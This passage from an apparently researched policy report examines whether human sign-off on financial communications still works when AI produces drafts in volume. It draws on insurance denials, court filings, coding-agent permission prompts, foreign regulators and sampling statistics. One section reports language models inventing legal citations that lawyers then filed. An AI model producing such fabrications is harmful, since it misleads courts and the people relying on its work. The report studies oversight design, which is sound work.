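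The volume of work overwhelmed the signers at Wells Fargo, but Cigna created much of its own volume by making sign-off cheap. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than having a doctor examine it. Once a doctor could deny 50 at a time, Cigna could profitably reject claims that it had previously paid. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and it went ahead. Something similar could happen at a broker-dealer if approval took almost no time, because promotions that were not worth 12 minutes of a principal's time would become worth sending.

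Wrong denials cost Cigna little. The company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If all the appeals over the nerve test succeeded, and the savings were spread evenly across claims, Cigna would give back about $120,000 of its $2.4 million in savings. Appeals were even rarer in federal data for 2021, where PBS reported that customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials. Few patients therefore tested whether denials were accurate, while the company tracked its doctors' speed with a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

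Appeals can have a high success rate. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, the chair of a House committee cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials of requests made before treatment. Those were not PXDX cases, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate for all PXDX denials could be much lower. But a patient at least receives a letter and a bill, unlike an investor who has read a misleading advertisement.

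### Influencer posts and missing review

Regulators can often find an unapproved communication by looking for the approval. In 2025, FINRA fined Robinhood Financial, an online broker, and its clearing affiliate $26 million and ordered payments of $3.75 million to customers. Global Relay's *FINRA fines Robinhood $26m for over a dozen rules violations* reports that FINRA found, among other violations, that Robinhood Financial had not reasonably supervised or kept copies of posts by social media influencers paid to promote the firm. Some of the posts were misleading because they made promises or were not fair and balanced.

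The failure to keep the posts suggests a missing system more than reviewers who fell behind. The firm had a clear commercial incentive, since the posts advertised it. Nobody outside FINRA can say how much of the fine was for the influencer posts, because it also covered failures in money-laundering controls, customer disclosures and trade reporting.

A nominal review is harder to prove than a missing one, because the firm can produce a name and date for every item. The proof came from sworn testimony and interviews in the foreclosure cases, and from internal spreadsheets and former employees in Cigna's case. For principals, the equivalent evidence would be the times at which they opened and approved each draft. Two hundred approvals in four minutes would be hard to reconcile with Rule 3110's statement that merely opening a communication is not enough. However, that rule covers correspondence,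 so FINRA would have to argue the point for retail communications under its general requirement of reasonable supervision.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

In US courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, including the earlier cases it cites. Language models sometimes invent such cases. An early and well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of decisions that address AI-generated falsehoods, records that a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in that case in June 2023, after lawyers relied on ChatGPT for legal research and submitted fabricated cases.

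The database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. A barrister's separate list of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

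These totals overstate how often professional sign-off failed. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, analyzed the database in October, when it held 1,492 US cases. In 885 of them, people representing themselves had relied on the false material, so no lawyer had signed. Lawyers were involved in 587, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those. Many of the others ended in a warning or a financial penalty. A principal's situation is much closer to that of these lawyers than to that of people representing themselves.

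Volume is a poor explanation for most of these failures. Even a lawyer who is short of time has only a limited number of citations to check in a filing, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out fairly quickly whether a case exists. Lawyers sign filings personally, their duty is well known, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the problem had continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and AI training courses. Lawyers, like the programmers who trusted code that had passed its automatic checks, may have found the output convincing.

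The penalties may have been too small to change this. Vaquill found that among the US lawyer cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, although the figures mix fines with payments for the other side's legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered the fake citations. It also quotes Pfefferkorn as saying that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice. Courts can also suspend lawyers. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months.

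But stiffer penalties do not seem to be the main reason for the recent fall. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, according to Robert. If that is right, bad filings fell because drafts contained fewer inventions (a lower b in the formula above), whether or not lawyers checked them more carefully (s may not have changed). The decline may also be overstated, because Charlotin may find more of the recent cases later.

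The database also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Courts handle a vast number of filings, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and corrected its inventions before signing, or how many false citations passed unnoticed. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations. He thinks that there are not that many cases and that these errors are not a major problem.

### Permission requests from AI agents

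AI coding agents ask for approval far more often than a colleague would. An agent typically waits for the user's permission before running a command that might change files or reach the internet. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

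Like any approval rate, the 97% does not by itself show rubber-stamping, and Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are probably safe.

The difference between commands and plans is more useful evidence, because it suggests that people who click through routine requests will still disagree when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, without thinking it is dangerous, and a technical command is harder to evaluate than a plan in ordinary language. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize how little attention people pay to permission requests, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of them with an automated check.

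Many users also choose to limit or switch off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either bypassed the requests entirely or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Some of those users may be working in a test environment where little can go wrong. Others have presumably decided that the requests aren't worth the interruption. Users can get dozens or hundreds of requests a day, and each one holds up a task they want to finish, so both the volume and their own incentives encourage them to switch the requests off.

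Formal penalties are mostly irrelevant here, because a user who approves a destructive command may lose their own work. That risk should encourage care, yet many users still prefer not to be asked. A principal who approves a misleading advertisement has less to lose directly, because the investor bears the first loss. The principal cannot lawfully switch off the approval requirement, and the nearest substitute is to approve without reading.

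### Failures leave better records than successes

When a principal stops a misleading brochure, the only trace is, at most, a rejected draft in the firm's files. By contrast, robo-signing led to federal investigations, and invented citations led to published court decisions. If 100 companies rely on mass sign-off, it fails badly at five, and investigators and journalists write only about those five, the public record will contain five failures and no successes.

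Some failures also go unrecorded. Ally's signer described his methods in depositions for individual foreclosure cases, and he would probably have continued longer if nobody had questioned him under oath. Companies whose signers are never questioned don't appear in the record as successes or failures, so the published cases could make mass sign-off look either worse or better than it is.

The foreclosure reviews are less vulnerable to this problem than the other cases. Although allegations against the industry prompted the investigation, HUD OIG chose the five servicers because they were the largest, and it found the same basic failure at all five. This is good evidence that the pressures were common to large servicers and not particular to one careless company. It does not show that smaller servicers behaved the same way.

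FINRA's filings are the only data here that include both good and bad approvals. The staff identified no fault in 90% of the items filed after use. Some of those items were sound because a principal had corrected them and others would have been sound without a principal's review, but the data do not show which are which.

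## How other regulated fields control what is said to the public

FINRA's filings all come from firms that must approve their retail communications in advance, so they can't be used to compare those firms with firms that don't have to. Regulators in related fields have set different rules. The table compares four fields by what needs approval, who approves it and when, and what evidence exists on the results.

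| Field | What needs approval | Who approves | When | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment advisers | Whatever the firm's procedures specify | Whoever the procedures name | The firm chooses | Examination findings, without rates |
| UK promotions by unauthorized businesses | Each promotion, unless an exemption applies | An authorized firm with specific permission | Before use | A review of ten approvers, and counts of promotions withdrawn |
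| Canadian investment dealers | Listed kinds of material, and the first use of a template | A designated supervisor | Before use for these, and afterwards or by sample for much of the rest | None in the regulator's guidance |
| US prescription drugs | Usually each item, by company custom | Medical, legal and regulatory staff | Before use, with a copy to the regulator at first use | Counts of enforcement letters |

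Two other US rules are close to FINRA's present one. As of 2025, Rule G-21 of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board required a principal to approve a dealer's municipal securities advertisements in writing before first use. The National Futures Association's Compliance Rule 2-29 required a supervisory employee, generally someone other than the author, to approve promotional material before first use. If the municipal rule stays in place, a broker-dealer that sells municipal bonds will still need a principal to approve its advertisements for them, even if FINRA drops its own requirement.

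### Investment advisers: a duty proposed and then dropped

Investment advisers charge for advice about securities, while broker-dealers mainly earn money from transactions. Many firms do both. A newsletter from such a firm's advisory side can look almost the same as one from its brokerage side, but only the brokerage newsletter may need a principal's approval.

In 2019, the SEC proposed to narrow this difference by requiring a designated employee to review and approve most of an adviser's advertisements before use and keep a written record. The SEC thought reviews might make violations less likely and the records would help its examiners. It dropped the proposed requirement in December 2020, when it adopted its Marketing Rule for advisers.

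The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the published text of that decision, sets out the objections to pre-approval. Many commenters said the requirement would burden firms, especially smaller ones, and duplicate policies most advisers already had. Some warned that an inflexible requirement would delay messages to clients when markets were volatile. Others pointed out that the proposed definition of an advertisement included messages to a single person, so a firm would have had to screen everything it sent to find out what needed approval.

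This last objection mostly stopped applying when the SEC excluded most one-to-one messages from the final definition. The SEC could also have narrowed the duty. Some commenters had asked for exceptions for answers built from pre-approved template language and for interactive social media, which would have produced a rule fairly close to FINRA's. Instead, the SEC dropped the requirement entirely and relied on its existing compliance rule, which requires advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations and to review them at least once a year.

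The SEC expects advisers' policies on advertisements to include "objective and testable means" of preventing violations. Its examples are approving advertisements in advance, approving templates, reviewing a sample chosen by risk, and doing spot checks. Advisers must also keep a copy of every advertisement, whereas previously they had to keep only those sent to ten or more people. If the SEC asks, they must be able to substantiate factual claims.

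The objections were about cost, duplication and delay. The SEC said that advance approval could be an effective part of a compliance program, and it did not conclude that reviewers miss faults. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves rule to allow testimonials in advertising* quotes the head of the Investment Adviser Association welcoming the decision to rely on compliance programs instead. The Marketing Rule is therefore a good precedent for giving firms a choice, but it does not support the claim that approval achieves little. It also predates the widespread use of generative AI, so the SEC was not responding to the volume of drafts that AI can produce.

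### What SEC examiners found afterwards

Advisers had to comply with the new rule from November 2022. In April 2024, the SEC's *Initial Observations Regarding Advisers Act Marketing Rule Compliance* reported that examiners had found untrue statements, omissions and unbalanced accounts of risk. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *SEC Risk Alert on Advisers Act Marketing Rule Compliance* lists many examples, including advisers who said they were free of all conflicts of interest when they had some. Other advertisements described a network of staff serving clients when one person did all the work, or showed cumulative profits that the advisers themselves believed were unachievable.

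Many advisers' policies called for advertisements to be approved before use, although no rule required it. The published findings do not establish that these approvals failed, because they do not show whether anyone had approved the faulty advertisements or how many advertisements the examiners read. Some firms had only informal, unwritten policies, or policies that did not cover their websites and social media, and the faults may have been concentrated there.

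Other firms had suitable policies and did not follow them. McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Marketing Rule Update* (2024) describes advisers whose procedures required every performance advertisement to show net performance (returns after fees), but whose advertisements left it out. A reviewer comparing the advertisements with the procedures should have caught the omission, as should fairly simple software.

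The SEC's *Additional Observations Regarding Advisers’ Compliance with the Advisers Act Marketing Rule* (2025), which covers testimonials, endorsements and third-party ratings, describes some faults that a reviewer could not have caught just by reading the advertisement. The most common fault in testimonials and endorsements was that firms published them without the required disclosures. In some cases the adviser had not recognized that an arrangement, such as a "refer-a-friend" program, produced an endorsement. Some advisers also relied on an exemption for payments of up to $1,000 because each payment to a promoter was below that limit, even though the total over 12 months was above it. A person approving one advertisement at a time would need the payment records to notice this.

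The SEC charged nine advisers with Marketing Rule violations in September 2023 and five more in April 2024. All five in the second group had put hypothetical performance on public websites without procedures to ensure that it suited the intended audience. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule* suggests that the SEC may now deal with technical breaches through examinations and reserve enforcement for more serious ones. If so, a drop in published cases would not show that advertisements had improved.

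Regulators have not revisited mandatory approval. The SEC staff's January 2026 guidance dealt with who may give a testimonial and how to calculate net performance (InvestmentNews, *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling*). In May 2026, the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state and provincial regulators, brought its model rules for state-registered advisers closer to the SEC's (NASAA, 2026).

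Advisers are still an imperfect guide to what would happen at broker-dealers. Advisers never had to make the check that the SEC declined to add, but broker-dealers have built departments around the one FINRA proposes to remove. Some firms would probably keep those departments and others would cut them, and the advisers' experience does not show how many would cut. The Marketing Rule also excludes advertisements for registered funds, so the examiners' findings do not directly cover most of what FINRA's own reviewers read.

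### The UK: choosing who may approve

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers. A business that the FCA has not authorized generally cannot promote an investment to the public unless an authorized firm approves the promotion first. Authorized firms can issue their own promotions without outside approval, so prior approval applies mainly where the regulator does not supervise the promoter directly.

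The UK has tightened this requirement, while FINRA is proposing to loosen its own. Since February 2024, authorized firms have needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for unauthorized businesses, under a reform known as the Section 21 Gateway, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA steps up action against misleading financial adverts*. The FCA said in a 2025 freedom of information response that 107 firms applied during the initial three-month application window. It had approved 75 and rejected one, 30 had withdrawn, and one was still waiting. Another 27 firms applied later, and 17 of them had received permission. The FCA had not cancelled any firm's permission.

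More than a quarter of the first applicants withdrew. Some may have expected a refusal, and others may have decided the work was no longer worth the trouble. Either way, the reform probably reduced the number of firms willing to approve promotions for others. That may be a benefit if the firms that withdrew were the least careful.

Vetting approvers has not prevented all unsound approvals. In May 2026, the FCA published a review of ten firms that approve promotions for others. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers* (2026), some had approved advertisements with unsubstantiated claims, let retail investors see promotions meant for professionals, or relied on third-party templates instead of making proper checks. One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites had to block retail customers. From the start of the process, the best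 firms applied the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

These firms approved promotions as a service while the regulator was paying particular attention to them, and some still passed unsubstantiated claims. That supports the experimental finding that competence and authority alone do not make a reviewer catch faults. But the FCA's published summary does not give the number of firms at fault or the share of their approvals that were bad, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate from it. Approvers also face different pressures from principals, since an outside approver may lose a client by refusing a promotion, while a principal may have to disappoint colleagues in sales.

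The FCA responded by asking for better approvals. Lucy Castledine, its director of consumer investments, told approvers to check that whatever they approve is clear, fair and not misleading, as reported in MoneyAge's *Firms must do more to protect consumers and prevent sanctions breaches*.

### Why the UK withdrawal figures are hard to read

Authorized firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after the FCA intervened, according to the regulator's *Financial promotions data 2024*. Finance Magnates' *FCA Applies New Tech* puts the figure at 10,008 in 2023 and fewer than 600 in 2021. Worse promotions alone cannot explain a more than 30-fold rise in three years. The FCA says it has used data and technology to crack down on harm, and it may be finding more of the faults that were always there.

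Large batches also distort the total, because one firm that clears out its archive can change the national figure. Financial Institutions News reports that 9,197 of the 2024 withdrawals, or 47%, involved claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers in return for a fee. Many of these promotions concerned housing disrepair and motor finance. It also reports that one large group of withdrawals included many old promotions taken down as a precaution. Linklaters, in *The FCA’s really hitting its stride on financial promotions interventions*, suspects that the regulator is increasing its spot checks while persuading single large firms to amend or withdraw promotions in bulk.

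The total covers promotions by authorized firms generally, so it does not show how many had been approved by an outside firm. It also comes without the number of promotions in circulation, so a fault rate cannot be calculated. More serious action was much rarer. *FCA financial promotions data 2024*, an entry in the government's data catalogue, records that 18 firms accepted restrictions on communicating or approving promotions and that the FCA imposed restrictions on two others.

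### Canada: a list written by the regulator

The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO) is Canada's counterpart to FINRA. Its guidance lets an investment dealer monitor communications by approving them before use, reviewing them afterwards or sampling them afterwards, but it reserves some material for prior approval. CIRO's *Review of Advertisements, Sales Literature and Correspondence* (2021) lists what a designated supervisor must approve:

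- research reports and market letters;
- telemarketing scripts and the texts of promotional seminars;
- original advertisements;
- anything used to solicit clients that contains performance reports or summaries.

Dealers may review some other material after use, even when it concerns particular investments, such as portfolio reports that software generates for clients, price charts for individual shares, and yields on specific bonds. Under the guidance, later review or sampling is suitable for individual uses of a template, daily comments on research the firm has already published, and correspondence with one client or a group of similar clients. A dealer that samples should specify in its procedures how often and by what technique it does so, and who must correct any problems. It should also record the corrections.

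Canada's rules are stricter than FINRA's on some items. A weekly note that only describes the market needs no principal's approval in the United States, but in Canada a market letter that covers conditions and forecasts needs a supervisor's approval. CIRO also says that general market commentary is neither advertising nor sales literature, so a Canadian dealer would still have to decide whether its note was a market letter or general commentary.

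A supervisor must approve a template advertisement the first time the firm uses it, but later versions need new approval only if the changes are material. A different representative's name or branch counts as a minor change. A language model that writes a new paragraph for each reader would usually change much more than a name, so this exception would help with mail-merged advertisements more than with most AI-generated ones.

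The guidance addresses a question that Rule 2210 leaves open by generally treating a message to more than one client as sales literature "whether or not purporting to be tailored" to their requirements. A representative writing to 400 clients could not avoid that category just by personalizing each copy. A supervisor would not necessarily have to approve the mailing, because sales literature as a whole is not on the list for prior approval. The definition also generally excludes messages that recommend a security or trading strategy. Those messages trigger Canada's suitability rules, which concern whether the recommendation is right for the client who receives it.

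CIRO has since been merging its rules for investment dealers with those for mutual fund dealers, and has republished the combined proposal for comment, according to Mondaq's *One Rulebook to Rule Them All*. The 2021 guidance is useful here as an example of how to design such rules, but it contains no figures on how many faulty items its different methods catch. FINRA proposes to let each firm decide which categories need approval, while CIRO sets a minimum list and gives firms discretion over the rest. A common list would stop a firm from exempting its riskiest material to save money, but it would need updating as new kinds of communication appeared.

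### Prescription drugs: company review and a copy to the regulator

A US drug company generally does not need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve an advertisement, but it must send the agency a copy with Form FDA-2253 when it first uses the material. Before that, the company usually has a medical reviewer check the science in each item, a lawyer consider liability, and a regulatory specialist compare the claims with the drug's approved labeling. This review is mostly industry custom, and it gives three specialists the judgments that a principal often has to make alone.

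The process still lets through material that the FDA considers misleading. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter* describes two e-mails to health professionals that a company had submitted on the form. The FDA decided that they misleadingly broadened the drug's approved use. Any reviewer could have compared the e-mails with that approved use, but a principal judging whether a stock recommendation has a reasonable basis usually has no official text to check it against.

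Filing also depends on the company's cooperation. In March 2026 or soon after, the FDA objected to a BioCorRx web page for the drug Lucemyra that displayed benefits prominently but hid safety information under a heading readers had to click. The company had not submitted the page to the FDA when it first published it, so no filing alerted the agency at launch.

The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion, which handles most such cases, has become much more active since September 2025. The agency sent more than 100 letters that month, according to Eglovitch's *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters* (2026). An untitled letter is less serious than a warning letter, but the FDA sends both to companies it believes have broken the law. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* counts more than 200 letters about prescription drug promotion that year, including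 74 to drug and biologic manufacturers. The office posted nine untitled letters and one warning letter in the first quarter of 2026, according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). The firm's bulletin for a later period, which includes the Lucemyra case, stresses that it is summarizing the agency's allegations.

The increase in letters followed a change in policy. Mintz's *FDA Flux February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) notes that Robert Kennedy, the health secretary, has said he would prefer to ban drug advertising aimed at consumers. As with the UK's withdrawals, the number of letters mainly reflects how hard the regulator is looking, since there is no reason to think that company reviewers became worse at their jobs in September 2025.

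The FDA has said that newly adopted AI tools will help it find violations, despite large staff cuts in its drug promotion office. Mondaq's *FDA Takes Aim at Drug Ads* treats the standard wording of many letters as evidence of the shift to AI, but this is weak evidence because officials can send form letters without AI. The article also reports that the agency intends to flag technical problems, such as frequent scene changes, that it would once have overlooked unless the advertisement was deceptive in more obvious ways. Software can check many advertisements for these problems, but it can detect a scene change more easily than an unfair account of a drug's risks.

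The speed of the FDA's new letters may matter more than their number. Some reached companies within weeks or even days of an advertisement's launch, according to Mintz. FINRA's reply can come about five weeks after a communication is first used. If a regulator responds within days, prior approval has less to prevent, although a quick response does not help readers who have already acted. The regulator would also have to keep up that speed for everything firms publish, and the FDA's quick letters concern only a few advertisements.

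No one appears to have published measurements of how AI drafting has changed the workload or error rate of companies' review staff in any of the four fields. The accounts from the FDA and FCA describe the regulators' own use of technology.

### Comparing fields that count different things

FINRA publishes the share of reviewed filings that were non-compliant. The other regulators mostly publish the kinds of fault they found or the number of withdrawals or letters. A count can rise because there are more bad promotions, firms are promoting more overall, or the regulator has bought better software. So nobody can rank the four systems by how well they protect the public.

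This is also why the lack of a visible collapse among investment advisers is weak evidence that prior approval does nothing. Suppose that mandatory approval would reduce the share of misleading adviser advertisements from 15% to 10%. Without it, clients would see 50% more misleading advertisements. Yet SEC examiners would report the same sorts of fault in either case, so only an enormous effect would be obvious from their public findings. The faults that UK approvers let through are equally weak evidence against approval, because no one knows how many others the approvers stopped.

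The audiences and penalties differ as well. A patient who sees a misleading drug advertisement usually needs a prescription, so a doctor has to agree before the patient can buy the drug. An investor may be able to buy a fund in minutes. UK approvers check promoters that the FCA does not directly supervise, so even a mediocre check may add something. A principal works inside a firm that FINRA already examines, and may add less or more than a UK approver, depending on how good the firm's other controls are.

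Regulators in other fields use several alternatives to a uniform pre-approval duty. The UK restricts who may approve communications, Canada reserves approval for listed material, and the FDA requires a copy at first use. FINRA could combine these measures by, for example, keeping prior approval for original advertisements and performance claims, letting firms review only a sample of routine variations, and asking for copies sooner.

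FINRA could also measure the effect of a change more easily than the other regulators, because it already counts faults in the material that firms file. It could publish separate fault rates for communications with and without a principal's prior approval. But firms would probably keep requiring approval for their riskiest material, which would make approval look less effective than it is. To avoid this, FINRA could let firms drop approval for the same category of communication on different, randomly chosen dates, and compare the filings of firms that had dropped it with those of firms still waiting.

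## Sampling: what it can and cannot assure

A principal who has time to read only 30 of the day's 3,000 drafts can use those 30 as a sample to judge or control the rest. How well this works depends on how the firm picks the sample, how many of its faults the principal recognizes, and what the firm does when the principal finds one.

### Choosing the sample

In random sampling, every draft has the same chance of selection, so the fault rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the fault rate overall. In stratified sampling, the firm sorts the drafts into groups (strata) and draws a random sample of a set size from each. In risk-weighted sampling, a draft's chance of selection rises with its risk score.

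Suppose 300 of the 3,000 drafts recommend a fund or quote its performance, and 32% of them are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 2,700. Then 150 drafts are faulty, or 5% of the total. A random sample of 30 will include 1.5 of them on average, while a stratified sample of 15 from each group will include about five. A principal who takes all 30 from the riskier group will see nine or ten, but will learn nothing about the 2,700 routine drafts, which contain more than a third of the faults.

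A firm that samples risky drafts more heavily has to correct for this when it estimates the overall fault rate. In the stratified sample, each risky draft represents 20 drafts and each routine one represents 180. If the principal finds five faulty drafts among the risky ones and none among the routine ones, the estimate is 100 faulty drafts in 3,000, or 3.3%. Dividing five by the 30 drafts sampled would give 17%.

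FINRA's proposal lists eight risk factors, and several could serve as strata for sampling. Software can usually sort drafts by product, author, medium and the author's record of past problems, and can detect performance figures, without anyone reading the text. But FINRA offers the list mainly to help firms decide what a principal should approve before use, and it sets no standard for the size or selection of a sample.

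The firm can also sample either before or after release. Before release, it holds a whole batch while the principal reads part of it, then releases or blocks the batch. After release, it can correct the record and repair the tool, but investors may already have acted on a faulty message.

### How firms already sample e-mail

Brokers have sampled e-mail for decades. FINRA's predecessors once required firms to review all their representatives' correspondence about soliciting or carrying out securities transactions. They relaxed the requirement in 1998 because the growth of e-mail had made it hard to follow, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). FINRA now gives much the same reason for changing the rule on retail communications.

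In the 2007 notice, FINRA describes two ways to select e-mails for review and advises firms to consider combining them. One is to search for words and phrases that may signal a problem. The firm should keep its list of search terms confidential, update it, and exclude its own disclaimers from the search, because a footer containing the word "guarantee" would flag every message. The firm does not have to read every flagged message if its procedures explain why. FINRA warns that keyword searches can miss text in images and encrypted files, and that a representative can evade them by avoiding the listed words.

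The other way is to read a randomly chosen percentage of messages. FINRA sets no minimum but expects the amount to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. A firm can use different percentages for different branches or people, and might read more e-mail from someone with a disciplinary history.

FINRA has disciplined firms whose samples it considered inadequate. In April 2019 it fined Wilson-Davis & Co., a broker with about 36 representatives, $32,500 for failings in its e-mail review (FINRA, 2019; settlement quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth*, 2019). The firm's president alternated weekly between reviewing 100 random e-mails and reviewing messages flagged by 24 search terms. FINRA found that the random sample was too small and took no account of which people or branches had sent the messages. Most of the search terms flagged very little, and two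 produced the vast majority of the flags.

Bill Singer, who wrote the post, objected that FINRA never specified how many e-mails would have been enough, or what a reasonable review would have caught. His criticism is fair, but arithmetic supports FINRA's point about individuals. A sample of 100 averages fewer than three e-mails per representative. If one representative sends an average share of the firm's e-mail and a fifth of those messages are improper, the sample has only a 43% chance of including any of the improper ones.

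Keyword lists have failed in several ways. Vigilant's *Failure of Properly Implementing WSPs* (2024), a compliance company's summary of a settlement, describes a firm that used its own name as a search term, although the name appeared in almost every e-mail. The firm reviewed only 0.26% of its e-mails over about four years. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* describes another broker that searched customer surveys for complaints with a keyword list it had built for a different purpose. The broker reported 2,423 complaints to FINRA and missed more than 1,600 others, or about 40% of the total.

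Selecting the right messages helps only if someone acts on them. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a representative who sent customers more than a thousand misleading e-mails about private placements (securities sold without a public offering). The firm's system flagged only 130 of them, but that many flags about one person should have been ample warning. FINRA found that the firm had failed to supervise the representative reasonably.

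### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer reads n random messages and finds no faults. If a share p of all the messages is faulty and the reviewer never misses a fault, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 sampled messages are clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad messages is about 1%. If the firm sent 10,000 messages, about 100 could still be bad.

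A reviewer who catches only a share s of faulty messages is more likely to find none in a sample. If a proportion p of all messages are faulty, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − sp)^n, so the upper bound on p rises to about 3/(ns). If a reviewer who catches 60% of faulty messages finds none in 300, the upper bound is about 1.7%, or 170 faulty messages in 10,000.

| Messages read, with no fault found | Upper bound if the reviewer catches every fault | Upper bound if the reviewer catches 60% |
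|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Reviewers may detect almost none of the faults they are not looking for, in which case a clean sample of any size does not rule those faults out. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2026* (2026) describes a firm whose staff regularly checked a sample of customers' account statements. They focused on whether the numbers were right and did not check whether each holding was in the right category, so they missed that some statements listed private-label mortgage securities, which have no government backing, as government agency bonds.

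The same arithmetic shows how large a sample must be to find a common fault. If 5% of messages are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty messages they read has an 84% chance of catching at least one in that sample, and would have to read 99 messages to raise that chance to 95%.

The total number of messages hardly affects these bounds as long as the sample is a small part of it. Reading 300 messages and finding no faults rules out a fault rate above 1% whether the firm sent 10,000 or a million. Sampling a fixed percentage therefore gives much weaker evidence when the firm sends fewer messages. A 1% sample of 3,000 messages is only 30, which leaves an upper bound of 9.5% even if the reviewer misses nothing, while a 1% sample of 100,000 is 1,000, which lowers the bound to 0.3%.

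Sampling is a poor way to find rare but severe faults. Suppose five of 10,000 messages promise guaranteed returns. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including any given message, so it has a 14% chance (1 − 0.97^5) of including at least one of the five. The firm would have to sample about 4,500 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 9,900 for a 95% chance of including all five. If a single such message could cause serious harm, the firm has to check every message for that fault with software, or have people read every message of the kind likely to contain it.

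### Passing or failing a whole batch

A firm that samples before release needs a rule for deciding whether to release the drafts nobody has read. Manufacturers have used such rules since the 1920s, when Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories. An inspector checks n random items from a batch. The whole batch, including the uninspected items, passes if no more than c of the n items are defective, where c is called the acceptance number, and fails otherwise.

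If a share p of the batch is faulty and the inspector misses nothing, the chance that the batch passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A graph of this chance against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal plan would pass every good batch and fail every bad one, so its curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the worst fault rate the firm will accept. Real curves slope, and a larger sample makes them steeper. The table gives points on the curves of two plans.

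| Share of the batch that is faulty | Chance of passing: read 60, allow no faults | Chance of passing: read 155, allow up to three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 62% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

The two plans are equally strict with batches that are 5% faulty, but the smaller plan wrongly fails nearly half of the batches that are only 1% faulty, compared with 7% for the larger plan. At 12 minutes per draft, one principal would need just over five days to review the larger plan's sample and two days to review the smaller plan's. Both plans become more lenient if the reviewer misses faulty drafts. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, the smaller plan passes 16% of the batches that are 5% faulty.

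In many of Dodge and Romig's plans, inspectors check every item in a failed batch and replace the defective ones. Under the smaller plan, this would keep the average fault rate of released items below about 0.6%, however bad the incoming batches were, provided the full check caught every fault. The average stays low because batches with few faults add little to it when they pass, and very bad batches seldom pass. But fully checking a failed batch of 3,000 drafts would take one principal 100 days.

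A firm with an AI tool might prefer to discard the failed batch and generate another, which costs very little. If it does this without fixing the tool, it will eventually get a bad batch through. If 5% of the messages in each new batch are faulty, each batch has about a 5% chance of passing the smaller plan, and by the 15th attempt the chance that at least one has passed is above 50%. The firm should therefore have to find and fix the cause before trying again, and keep a record of every failed batch.

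A firm also has to batch together drafts from the same instructions, model version and data source, because they are likely to share faults. If it mixes 100 drafts from a badly faulty tool with 2,900 from a sound one, the faulty tool's drafts may pass because the sample contains so few of them.

Firms could already use batch sampling for correspondence. Under the proposal, they could also use it for retail communications that their procedures exempt from individual approval.

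### Skim 3,000 drafts or read 30?

Suppose again that 150 of the day's 3,000 drafts are faulty. One principal could spend 7.2 seconds on every draft or 12 minutes on each of 30 chosen at random. No experiment has measured reviewers' sensitivity at these speeds, so assume it is 10% for the quick look and 80% for the full reading. The 80% is generous, given how many faults the doctors and programmers missed.

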